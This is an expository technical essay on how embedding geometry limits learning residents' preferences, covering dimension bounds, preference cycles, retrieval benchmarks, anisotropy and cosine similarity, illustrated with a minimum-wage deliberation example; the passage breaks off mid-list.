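Suppose Dana compares pairs of comments and the software looks for a weighted sum that matches her choices. For pair i, let zᵢ be the first comment's vector minus the second's. The weights w match her choices if w · zᵢ is positive when she picked the first comment and negative when she picked the second.

With d coordinates, the software can always do this for d comparisons, as long as the vectors zᵢ are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). It sets cᵢ to +1 or −1 to match each choice and solves

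w · zᵢ = cᵢ for i = 1, …, d

These d equations in d unknowns have exactly one solution, whatever the choices were. With the 2,048-number vectors in Sun and colleagues' experiments, a set of weights could therefore fit any answers to 2,048 such comparisons. Even if Dana had chosen by coin toss, the weights would fit her answers, but they would be useless for predicting her next choice.

The weights may also be very large. If z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (1, 0.02), and Dana picks the first comment in one pair and the second in the other, the solution is w = (1, −100). Weights this large take many votes to learn, as with the two timetables in the first section.

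The dimension d starts to limit how one person's preferences can be represented when there are many statements. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a consequence of Radon's theorem, a result in geometry. Once there are more than d + 1 items, there is always some set of items that a weighted sum with a cut-off cannot separate from the rest.

Two coordinates and four proposals are enough to see why. Let one coordinate be 1 for a large raise and 0 for a small one, and let the other be 1 for a fast raise and 0 for a slow one. A resident approves of a large raise if it is slow and a small raise if it is fast, and rejects the other two combinations. With any weights w₁ and w₂:

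- approved: score(large, slow) + score(small, fast) = w₁ + w₂
- rejected: score(large, fast) + score(small, slow) = w₁ + w₂

The two approved proposals have the same total score as the two rejected ones, so the approved pair cannot both be above the cut-off while the rejected pair are both below it. Adding a third coordinate, equal to 1 only for a raise that is both large and fast, makes this possible. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the approved proposals score 1 and the rejected ones score 0.

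A city that represents 500 comments with 768 coordinates each is well below this limit. If no comment's vector is a linear combination of the others, a weighted sum of the coordinates can reproduce any ranking of the comments, and each resident can have different weights. A flexible neural network can give any scores to distinct vectors, in any number of dimensions. The limits below apply to scorers that use distances, angles or weighted sums.

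### Three residents who do not fit on a line

The trouble with sharing a space is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the city is considering three policies:

- a: raise the minimum wage for everyone
- b: raise it only at large employers
- c: leave it alone and give low earners a tax credit

Dana ranks them a, b, c. A café owner ranks them b, c, a, because the general raise would cost her the most. A third resident, who wants every employer to face the same rule, ranks them c, a, b.

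All three rankings are reasonable, but no ideal-point model on a line can represent them all. Wherever the software puts the policies, one of them lies between the other two. Nobody can rank that middle policy last, because anyone to its left is nearer to it than to the policy on the right, and anyone to its right is nearer to it than to the policy on the left. Dana ranks c last, the café owner ranks a last, and the third resident ranks b last, so none of the policies can be in the middle.

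*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) uses the same rankings to illustrate a problem that Condorcet described in 1785. Two of the three residents prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so every policy loses to another by a majority. This cannot happen when everyone's preferences fit on a line. If the city's software forces residents onto a line anyway, it will always find a policy that no other beats, even when there is no such policy in the residents' real votes.

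A second dimension is enough here. Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, give positions in the plane that accommodate every possible ranking of three options. With a at (0, 2), b at (2, −1) and c at (−2, −1), the distances are:

| Resident | Position | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (a, b, c) | (2, 2) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Café owner (b, c, a) | (1, −1) | 3.16 | 1 | 3 |
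| Third resident (c, a, b) | (−2, 0) | 2.83 | 4.12 | 1 |

### How many dimensions a group needs

The same pattern with four people and four options does not fit in a plane. In 2007, the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier proved the general result that a cycle of k people and k options does not fit in k − 2 dimensions or fewer. They also showed that for I people and A options, some sets of rankings need at least min(I − 1, A − 1) dimensions.

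It never takes many more dimensions than this, because the smaller of I and A − 1 is always enough. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) extended this result to a family of distance measures. One of its constructions gives each person their own axis. An option's coordinate on that axis is the negative of the rank that person gives it, and the person is placed far along the axis in the positive direction, so the options they rank higher are nearer to them. For 300 residents and 500 comments, this takes 300 dimensions. The construction only records everyone's ranking, so it doesn't help predict what a new resident will think.

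Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, studied how often a space with fewer dimensions fails to represent preferences by calculating a lower bound on the chance that a random set of rankings contains one of Bogomolnaia and Laslier's cycles.

Ten random rankings of three given options have a 57% chance of including all three orders of one particular cycle, which a line cannot represent. Thirty options contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one group has such a cycle is 1 − 0.43¹⁰, or 99.98%. For a plane, the same formula shows only that the chance of failure is at least 6%, but with 100 people instead of ten, that figure rises above 99.99%. Extra dimensions help a great deal, but almost all sets of rankings remain impossible to represent when the dimension is small compared with both the number of people and the number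 of options.

A failure could be as small as one pair of options in the wrong order, so Thorburn and colleagues also estimated the size of the error. They suppose that software has fitted a space as well as possible to a large set of rankings. The software then takes a new person's random ranking and finds the nearest ranking that the space can represent. In some cases, the two rankings disagree on at least 7% of pairs, on average. This bound applies only if the original set contains at least as many different rankings as the space can represent.

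Both results assume that all rankings are equally likely. This is a strong assumption, because it means that someone who ranks "raise it to $15" first is no more likely than anyone else to rank "raise it to fifteen dollars" second. Real preferences have more structure, so "almost all" does not apply to real deliberations. Even 7% would be a small part of the error that already occurs, since the best existing encoder got about 35% of comparisons wrong in Blair and colleagues' tests on natural data. But the bound accounts for only one kind of obstruction, so the true error for random rankings could be higher.

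### How much room for error costs

A model that ranks every option correctly, but with tiny differences in score, will fail as soon as someone rewords a comment or rounds the vectors. Weller and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a search engine needs to return any set of k documents out of n with a given margin. Each document i has a vector vᵢ of length 1. For each set S of k documents, there must be a query vector u_S, also of length 1, that scores every document in S at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is the margin.

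Their proof packs balls into a larger ball:

1. Take two different sets S and T, a document i that is only in S, and a document j that is only in T. Then u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ.
2. Adding these gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. Since vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2, the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
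4. Volume in d dimensions grows with the radius to the power d, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls.

There has to be one ball for each of the C(n, k) possible sets, so

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Weller and colleagues write about search, so applying their bound to preferences is an inference. The query becomes a person, and the returned documents become the statements that the person approves of. The geometry is the same when the scorer is a weighted sum. But when applied to preferences, the bound assumes that for every set of k statements, someone might approve of exactly that set.

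Suppose each resident approves of 10 comments out of 500, and the city wants a margin of 0.1. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 10 comments, and the bound is 46.95 / 2.40 = 19.6, so the space needs at least 20 dimensions. An encoder with 768 dimensions is well above this minimum, although the bound does not guarantee that 20 would be enough.

Weller and colleagues find that larger sets need many more dimensions. With a margin of 0.1, returning any 1,000 documents out of a million takes at least 3,296 dimensions. This comparison is misleading because, in their largest cases, no number of dimensions makes that margin possible. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the number of documents returned, k, is much smaller than the total, n, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are.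 That limit is 0.016 for k = 1,000, and it falls below 0.1 once k passes about 25.

Bangachev and colleagues also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best possible. Because this number grows only logarithmically with n, an encoder that outputs a thousand numbers can serve a collection of billions of documents. Going from 500 comments to 5,000 increases the number of dimensions needed, but by much less than a factor of ten.

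If no minimum margin is required, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to represent every choice of k approved comments, however many comments there are. For 10 approved comments, 21 dimensions are enough. But with 500 comments, the known construction guarantees a margin of only about 5 × 10⁻⁶¹. An ordinary 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so no real system could use this space, even though it can represent every preference in theory.

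### What experiments add to the bound

Weller and colleagues also tried to find the limit by experiment. They dropped the text entirely and let an optimiser move the document and query vectors wherever it liked, so that no encoder could do better with the same training method. They set k = 2 and added documents until the optimiser could no longer retrieve every pair:

| Dimensions | Documents at the breaking point |
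|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 32 | 296 |
| 45 | 626 |

Weller and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to these results and extended it to the dimensions of real encoders, which gave a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. That is a long extrapolation from results that stop at 45 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss, which is common for image-text encoders. With this loss, the embeddings needed close to 5 dimensions, the theoretical minimum for k = 2, almost regardless of the number of documents. The breaking points therefore come mostly from the training loss, not from the geometry. They may still matter in practice, because Weller and colleagues used the same kind of contrastive loss that developers use for most text encoders.

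The best-known test with real text is LIMIT, by Weller and colleagues. Each document is a short profile listing a few dozen things a person likes, such as "Jon likes apples", and each query asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has exactly two correct profiles. These come from a set of 46, and nearly every possible pair in that set is the answer to some query. LIMIT-small contains only those 46 profiles, and the full version adds almost 50,000 others.

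The task is trivial for a person with a list, but encoders do badly. On the full version, the best single-vector encoder that Weller and colleagues tested found only 18.9% of the correct profiles in its top 100 results. On LIMIT-small, systems that keep several vectors per text do much better, including the recent *UIBK-Embedding* (2026):

| System | Correct profiles in the top two (%) |
|---|---|
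| Qwen3 Embedding, one vector of 4,096 numbers | 19.0 |
| Promptriever, one vector of 4,096 numbers | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors | 83.5 |
| UIBK-Embedding, several vectors | 91.4 |
| BM25, keyword search | 97.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that processed all 46 profiles and 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. Keyword search does well partly because the queries repeat the profiles' exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms, keyword search's score fell by almost 90%.

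The evidence suggests that one vector is large enough to hold all these likes. In the free-vector experiment, 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested the vectors of real encoders. They kept the document vectors fixed and used an optimiser that knew the right answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these query vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the correct documents.

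The encoders' own query vectors performed far worse than this. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B found every correct profile for the training queries but only 6.8% of them for new queries, although all 46 relevant profiles had appeared in training. A fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task for which a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to find that network.

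When a deliberation tool takes the embedding of Dana's comment as her position, it relies on the encoder to put her in the right place, as a search engine does with a query. When software fits weights to her votes, it works more like Wikum and colleagues' direct search. Their results suggest that the right weights often exist for a given set of comment vectors, even when her own comment is a poor guide to them. But their optimiser was given the correct answer for every document, and Dana will vote on only a handful of comments, so the software may not find those weights.

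Geometry is still an obstacle for some tasks. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that some ranking tasks require single vectors to be exponentially larger than a representation with several vectors per text. They turned these tasks into a benchmark called ANDOR, on which single-vector encoders did poorly and improved only marginally with fine-tuning.

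### Preferences that go in a circle

A scorer that reduces each text to a single number and compares the numbers cannot represent cyclic preferences, however many dimensions the embedding has. Suppose one person prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The scorer would need s_a > s_b, s_b > s_c and s_c > s_a, but the first two imply s_a > s_c. Bradley-Terry, cosine similarity to a fixed comment and the ideal-point model all have this limitation.

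The training data for a shared reward model can contain the same cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent, because the comparisons come from many people. In the minimum-wage example, each resident ranks the three policies consistently, yet two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three policies the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the residents had no preferences.

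Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a scorer that takes two texts at once. In its smallest version, each text i has a vector of two numbers, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the score for preferring i to j is

s(i over j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

Swapping the texts reverses the sign, as it should. For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from i to j. If a, b and c are at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, each is 120° behind the next, and

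s(a over b) = s(b over c) = s(c over a) = sin 120° = 0.87

The logistic function turns this into a 70% preference for a over b, for b over c and for c over a. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every text has the vector (rᵢ, 1), which makes the score rᵢ − rⱼ. Larger versions add up the scores from several pairs of numbers, and with enough pairs they can reproduce any table of pairwise preferences. This kind of model needs to process each text only once, unlike models that take both texts as input together.

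Zhang and colleagues tested the model on chatbot comparisons that they had arranged into cycles, for example by ranking honesty above truthfulness, truthfulness above helpfulness and helpfulness above honesty. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Bradley-Terry models produce a ranking, and any ranking gets at least one comparison in each cycle wrong, so they cannot exceed 66.7% if the three types are equally common. It is therefore slightly unfair of Zhang and colleagues to liken their scores to random guessing.

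The artificial cycles show what the scorer can represent, but not how often people have cyclic preferences. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the scorer raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. The improvement may have come from the scorer's extra flexibility and had little to do with cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the scorer by treating the consistent and cyclic parts of preferences separately.

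If the software allows cycles, it can report that residents prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The city then has no top choice and needs another rule to pick one. Bradley-Terry always produces a ranking, but by choosing it, the developers decided before seeing any votes that there would be one.

### Do real opinions need many dimensions?

People's opinions are far from random, and they may vary in only a few ways. Blair and colleagues assume that a small subspace contains everything relevant to preference on a topic. Political scientists usually represent voters in one to three dimensions. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that found Condorcet cycles to be rare in real elections.

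A group can have no majority cycle and still not fit on a line, so the rarity of cycles is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two more residents share Dana's ranking. Four of the five residents now prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and three prefer a to c. The cycle is gone and a wins, but the five still do not fit on a line, because the café owner and the third resident have kept their rankings. Elections also offer a short list of candidates, whereas a deliberation can produce hundreds of comments. Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work finding that low-dimensional Euclidean models fit real political preferences poorly.

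An encoder with 768 or more coordinates probably has enough dimensions for a deliberation with a few hundred comments. Having too few dimensions is a more serious concern when developers shorten vectors to save space or reduce opinions to a two-dimensional map. On LIMIT-small, shortening Promptriever's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 32 reduced its score from 54.3% to 6.1%, although its developers had not trained it to work with shortened vectors.

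Even if a few dimensions are enough to represent most people's preferences, software still has to keep the right ones. Suppose 950 residents care only about whether the minimum wage rises, and 50 small employers care mainly about how fast it rises. A method that keeps the directions along which votes vary most will keep the split between supporters and opponents. The timetable accounts for little of the total variation, so it is among the first things the method discards.

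## How uneven spread makes some preferences costly to learn

An encoder can keep a distinction but make it hard to learn, as with the two timetables for raising the minimum wage, whose vectors barely differed. Such small differences are common because embeddings usually vary a lot along a few directions and little along the rest, which researchers call anisotropy. With a limited number of votes, software mostly learns preferences that lie along the directions where embeddings vary most.

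### How researchers measure the spread

The simplest measure of uneven spread is the average cosine similarity between random texts or words. Kawin Ethayarajh showed in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) that in the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, the average similarity between two random words is close to 1, the maximum.

This measure can mislead in both directions. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate, but a coordinate that is the same for every text doesn't affect the distances between texts or the difference between two weighted sums. If half the texts are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), the average cosine is about 0, even though all the variation lies along one line.

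In a real example, Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, extracted sentence vectors from a small language model, Mamba-130M, in several ways and trained a probe on each. A probe is a small model trained on frozen embeddings to test whether a property can be read from them. With one kind of vector, whose average cosine was 0.9992, the probe for grammatical acceptability put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Wagh and Singh blame the near-identical directions of the vectors. But a high average cosine alone doesn't explain the failure, because another kind of vector had an even higher one, 0.9999, and its probe did not put every sentence in one class. The vectors that failed on grammar also let a probe classify sentiment with 79% accuracy.

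Another measure is the share of the variance that lies along the direction in which the vectors vary most. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) uses a variant, the share that belongs to the most variable coordinate. In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates has 41% of the variance. Unlike the average cosine, this measure ignores any offset that all the vectors share, but it doesn't show how the remaining variance is distributed.

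IsoScore takes every direction into account. It compares the vectors' covariance matrix with that of a perfectly even cloud and gives a score from 0 (very uneven) to 1 (even). It is a rescaled version of the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the vectors really use:

PR = (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)² / (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation along the i-th principal component, and d is the number of coordinates. PR is d when the variance is equal along all components and 1 when all the variance lies along one of them.

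Suppose an embedding has ten directions. Nine have a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth, which separates the two timetables, has a standard deviation of 0.1. PR is 9.02, IsoScore is 0.89, and the widest direction has only 11% of the variance. These measures make the space look nearly even, although the timetable direction has a hundredth of the variance of each of the others. The measures describe the vectors as a whole, so none can show which distinctions lie along the narrow directions.

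### What a narrow direction costs

Suppose residents rate comments, and the software fits a weight w to one direction by ridge regression. It minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + λw²

where yᵢ is a rating, xᵢ is the comment's position along the direction, and both are measured from their averages. The penalty λ discourages large weights. The solution is Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ). With n ratings and a standard deviation of σ, Σxᵢ² is about nσ², so on average

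fitted weight = true weight × nσ² / (nσ² + λ)

The same formula applies to each principal component separately, because the components are uncorrelated. With λ = 10:

| Standard deviation σ | Ratings n | nσ² | Share of the true weight recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.91 |

If stance has a standard deviation of 1 and the timetable has a standard deviation of 0.1, the city can recover most of the weight on stance from 100 ratings, but it needs 10,000 to recover the weight on the timetable equally well.

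Ridge regression's penalty is mathematically equivalent to assuming, before any residents vote, that every weight comes from the same bell curve centred on zero. A direction's typical effect on ratings is its weight times its standard deviation, so the penalty builds in the assumption that the timetable affects ratings a tenth as much as stance does. Nobody has asked the residents whether this is true, and the assumption comes only from how widely the encoder happens to spread the two distinctions.

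Without the penalty, the spread would not matter, because in ordinary least squares, multiplying a coordinate by ten divides its weight by ten and leaves the predictions unchanged. But with 768 coordinates and only 100 ratings, infinitely many sets of weights fit the ratings perfectly, so the developers need a rule for choosing among them, and most rules favour small weights.

The developers could also reduce λ. With λ = 0.1, the software would recover 91% of the timetable's weight from 100 ratings. However, the weaker penalty would also cause the software to start fitting hundreds of other narrow directions, many of which may reflect only accidents of wording.

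### From ratings to pairwise choices

The same problem arises when people choose between two texts. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain that fitting a Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum is the same as logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors. For a single direction, the information that the choices provide about the weight is

Σ zᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where zᵢ is the difference between the two texts along that direction and pᵢ is the probability that the first text wins. This quantity takes the place of nσ². For random pairs, zᵢ² averages 2σ², and for close choices pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 1/4, so n comparisons provide about nσ²/2. With a penalty of λw²/2 and small differences in score, the software recovers roughly

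(nσ²/2) / (nσ²/2 + λ)

of the true weight. For n = 100 and λ = 10, that is 0.83 when σ is 1 and 0.05 when σ is 0.1. Bringing the narrow direction up to 0.83 again takes 10,000 comparisons. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes the same shrinkage towards zero when a quadratic penalty applies to the Bradley-Terry scores themselves.

A vote also provides less information when the choice is easy. If stance makes a resident 95% certain to pick one comment, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, about a fifth of its maximum, so her vote provides only about a fifth as much information about the timetable as a close choice between two comments whose timetables differ equally. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that inattention has a similar effect. If people respond half as strongly to the difference between two texts, the maximum information a single choice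 can provide about that difference falls to a quarter of what it was.

Developers can compensate by choosing the pairs carefully. Shen and colleagues recommend pairs whose vectors differ a lot but whose outcome is uncertain. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and two rules from classical experimental design did best. One of these favours pairs that differ along directions earlier pairs have barely covered, which could help with the timetable. But they applied the rules to the last layer of a trained reward model, and a distinction could already have weakened by that layer.

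### Do human-like similarities make values easier to learn?

This reasoning suggests that people's values should be easier to learn if the encoder's widest directions match the differences that people themselves consider large. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a version of this idea:

1. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office."
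2. They asked people how similar the actions were, and had them rate each action from 0 to 100 on ten values, averaging the ratings of 20 people.
3. They computed similarities between the actions with 16 embedding models and asked four GPT models for similarity ratings.
4. They measured each model's "representational alignment", the rank correlation between its similarities and the human ones.
5. They gave each model's similarities to a simulated agent, which tried to choose highly rated actions. It had 1,000 rounds to learn from 25 of the actions, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

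The agent could not change the similarities, just as software with a frozen encoder cannot change the vectors. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's alignment and the average rating of the actions that the agent chose:

| Value | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
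| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

More human-like similarities were associated with better choices among new actions for nine of the ten values. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty is the exception because it depends on a person's own abilities, so an average rating does not reflect a shared view. Relying on average ratings is a serious limitation for deliberation, where people's disagreements are central.

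Their theory predicts that errors in the similarities between old and new actions reduce performance on new actions more than errors in the similarities among old actions do. The results match this prediction. For morality, alignment correlates with performance on new actions at 0.77 when measured only on pairs of an old and a new action, and at 0.50 when measured only on pairs of old actions.

The evidence that alignment makes learning safer is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the agents with more human-like similarities chose badly rated actions slightly more often while learning.

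The correlations do not establish that alignment improves performance, because a model with human-like similarities might also be better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues provided stronger evidence in a follow-up experiment, where they gradually blended each model's similarities with the human ones and performance improved for every model. Their simulations are less convincing because they built the "aligned" similarities from the same scores that the agent had to learn.

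No single measure of similarity is best for every goal. Another experiment used similarities based on the length of each description. An agent with these similarities was better at finding long descriptions than one with human similarities (average reward 80.4 against 70.2), but much worse at learning morality (44.1 against 80.0).

It is also unclear whether human similarity judgments would help the software tell Dana from her opponent. People might well rate "should rise to $15" and "should not rise to $15" as similar, which the rating scale behind the encoder benchmarks encourages. The 50 actions all came from one category of an ethics dataset, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

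### Is uneven spread harmful in itself?

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) subtracted the average vector from a set of word embeddings and removed a few of the directions along which the embeddings varied most. This consistently improved results on word similarity, analogies, sentence similarity and text classification. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity in language models and hide information that the embeddings still contain.

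Others doubted that uneven spread does much harm. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, cite a 2023 study by Mira Ait-Saada and Mohamed Nadif which found that anisotropy did not hurt text clustering. They also cite work in which spreading embeddings more evenly often brought no significant gain. More recent papers suggest that both sides were partly right, because the effect depends on the encoder, the task and the cause of the uneven spread.

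Parupudi compared 19 encoders on seven datasets of sentence similarity, paraphrase and inference. He classed nine as crowded, because one coordinate had more than 1% of the variance, and ten as well spread. The crowded ones were mostly plain language models not trained to compare texts. Their rank correlation between cosine similarity and human labels averaged 0.324, and removing the ten widest directions raised it to 0.417. For the well-spread encoders, the correlation averaged 0.602, and the same step lowered it by 0.014. This is because the widest directions were mostly noise in the crowded encoders but carried useful information in the well-spread ones.

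Wording can still outweigh stance when embeddings are evenly spread. BGE-large is one of the well-spread encoders, yet it did badly on Blair and colleagues' hard triplets.

How evenly an encoder spreads its embeddings also depends on the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) studied encoders that accept instructions. With instructions for classification, the encoder gte-Qwen2 had an IsoScore of 0.005, which corresponds to about 20 equally used directions out of 3,584. With instructions for sentence similarity, the score was 0.078, or about 280 directions. Classification accuracy barely fell when they kept only the first 8 coordinates, but shortening the embeddings hurt retrieval and sentence similarity much more.

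This fits the ridge calculation. Broad labels, such as whether a review is positive, probably lie along the widest directions, so they are easy to learn even in a very uneven space. The results also mean that a developer can rewrite a sentence of instructions to change which distinctions are easy to learn.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the cause of the crowding matters most. They point out that the average cosine distance between sentences is about 0.2 for e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet, though the three perform similarly in practice. They consider crowding harmful when it comes from mixing different meanings in one text. If a text's vector is the average of k sentence vectors of length 1, and the average cosine distance between those sentences is C, then the average cosine similarity between the text and its own sentences is

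√(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

Suppose a resident's comment makes several unrelated points and C is 0.8. The similarity between the comment's vector and each sentence's vector is 0.77 if the comment has two sentences and 0.53 if it has ten. If only one of the ten sentences mentions the timetable, that sentence has little influence on the comment's vector. Real encoders do not simply average sentences, but Gao and colleagues found a strong rank correlation (0.88) with bge-large between how varied a text's sentences are and how far the text's vector lies from theirs.

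In the same study's search tests, lengthening every sentence by repeating it left the top result nearly the same. When different sentences were joined, the top result stayed the same only about 70% of the time, and less often for longer texts. The test with joined sentences somewhat exaggerates the harm, because a text with new content should have different neighbours.

Some of the unevenness comes from technical settings that have nothing to do with meaning. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models and found that batch size and weight decay strongly affected the geometry of the output layer. None of the geometric measures reliably predicted how well a model would perform. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues suggest that training amplifies a few directions that may reflect syntax and word frequency more than meaning.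 *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the word embeddings of six recent models and found that those of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times more anisotropic than the next highest.

These studies mostly test whether uneven spread hurts tasks like search, clustering and classification. An encoder could do well on all of them and still represent the timetable in a direction with little spread. The ridge calculation shows how much harder that would make preferences about the timetable to learn, but none of the studies measures how often the distinctions people care about fall in such directions.

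### When cosine values are arbitrary

Cosine similarity has a further problem when the vectors come from a model of people's choices. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a rating from their dot product. With some training methods, a developer can stretch a coordinate of every item and shrink the same coordinate of every user without changing any prediction:

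| | User | Item A | Item B | Predicted ratings | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| Rescaled | (0.3, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0.98 |

Both versions fit the data equally well, but the items are unrelated in one and nearly identical in the other. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues rescale the vectors so that every item has zero similarity to every other item.

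This freedom exists when developers penalise the product of the user and item vectors in training, and it makes the cosine values arbitrary. Penalising each set of vectors separately makes the values unique, although not necessarily a good measure of similarity. The solution for the product penalty contains the factor 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ is a singular value of the data. For centred data, σᵢ² is n times the variance along the corresponding direction, so this is the same shrinkage as in ridge regression.

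*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the problem disappears if developers keep every item vector at length 1 during training, because rescaling a coordinate would then change the lengths and break the rule. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their angles. The proof overlooks some special arrangements of items, but these are unlikely when the items are many and varied.

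Most text encoders for comparing sentences use cosine similarity during training, so the cosine between Dana's comment and another is not arbitrary in this sense, though it can still measure the wrong thing. The problem is more likely on a deliberation platform that estimates hidden traits from votes. If the platform uses cosine to find participants with similar views, its groups could depend on a technical choice of penalty.

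Several experiments show that cosine similarity can be a misleading measure of what embeddings contain. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, used the model Electra to compute different kinds of vector for the same sentences. Two kinds were almost at right angles, yet they performed about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning. With RoBERTa, the corresponding vectors were close together but performed very differently. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments.

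A fitted scorer can recover some of what cosine misses. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested how well encoders capture the relations between measurements. For e5-large-v2, replacing cosine with a ridge regression on the differences between vectors raised the rank correlation from 0.36 to 0.48. Across all the encoders, the correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. Either the embeddings don't contain most of the information that cosine misses, or it lies in directions too narrow for the regression to use.

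### What the usual repairs assume

Developers can adjust the spread before collecting any votes. The three common methods are centring, removing the widest directions and whitening, and each changes which differences count.

Centring subtracts the average vector from every vector. This does not affect distances or Bradley-Terry predictions from a weighted sum, because the average cancels out, but it can change cosine similarity dramatically. Suppose 90 residents support a raise (+1) and 10 oppose it (−1), and that a second coordinate, equally often +1 and −1 in each group, records whether they write about rent or about shops. The average stance is 0.8, so centring moves supporters to 0.2 and opponents to −1.8:

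| Two residents with the same stance but different themes | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 0 | −0.92 |
| Opponents | 0 | 0.53 |

After centring, the opponents look alike because they share an unusual view, while the supporters' shared view adds little to their similarity. This might be useful for finding minority groups, but it makes similarity depend on who else took part. Centring on the average of another collection, such as Wikipedia articles, would give different results.

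The second method goes further. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) sets out the steps of Mu and Viswanath's procedure:

1. Subtract the average vector.
2. Find the principal components.
3. Subtract each vector's projection onto the top k components, where the developer chooses k.

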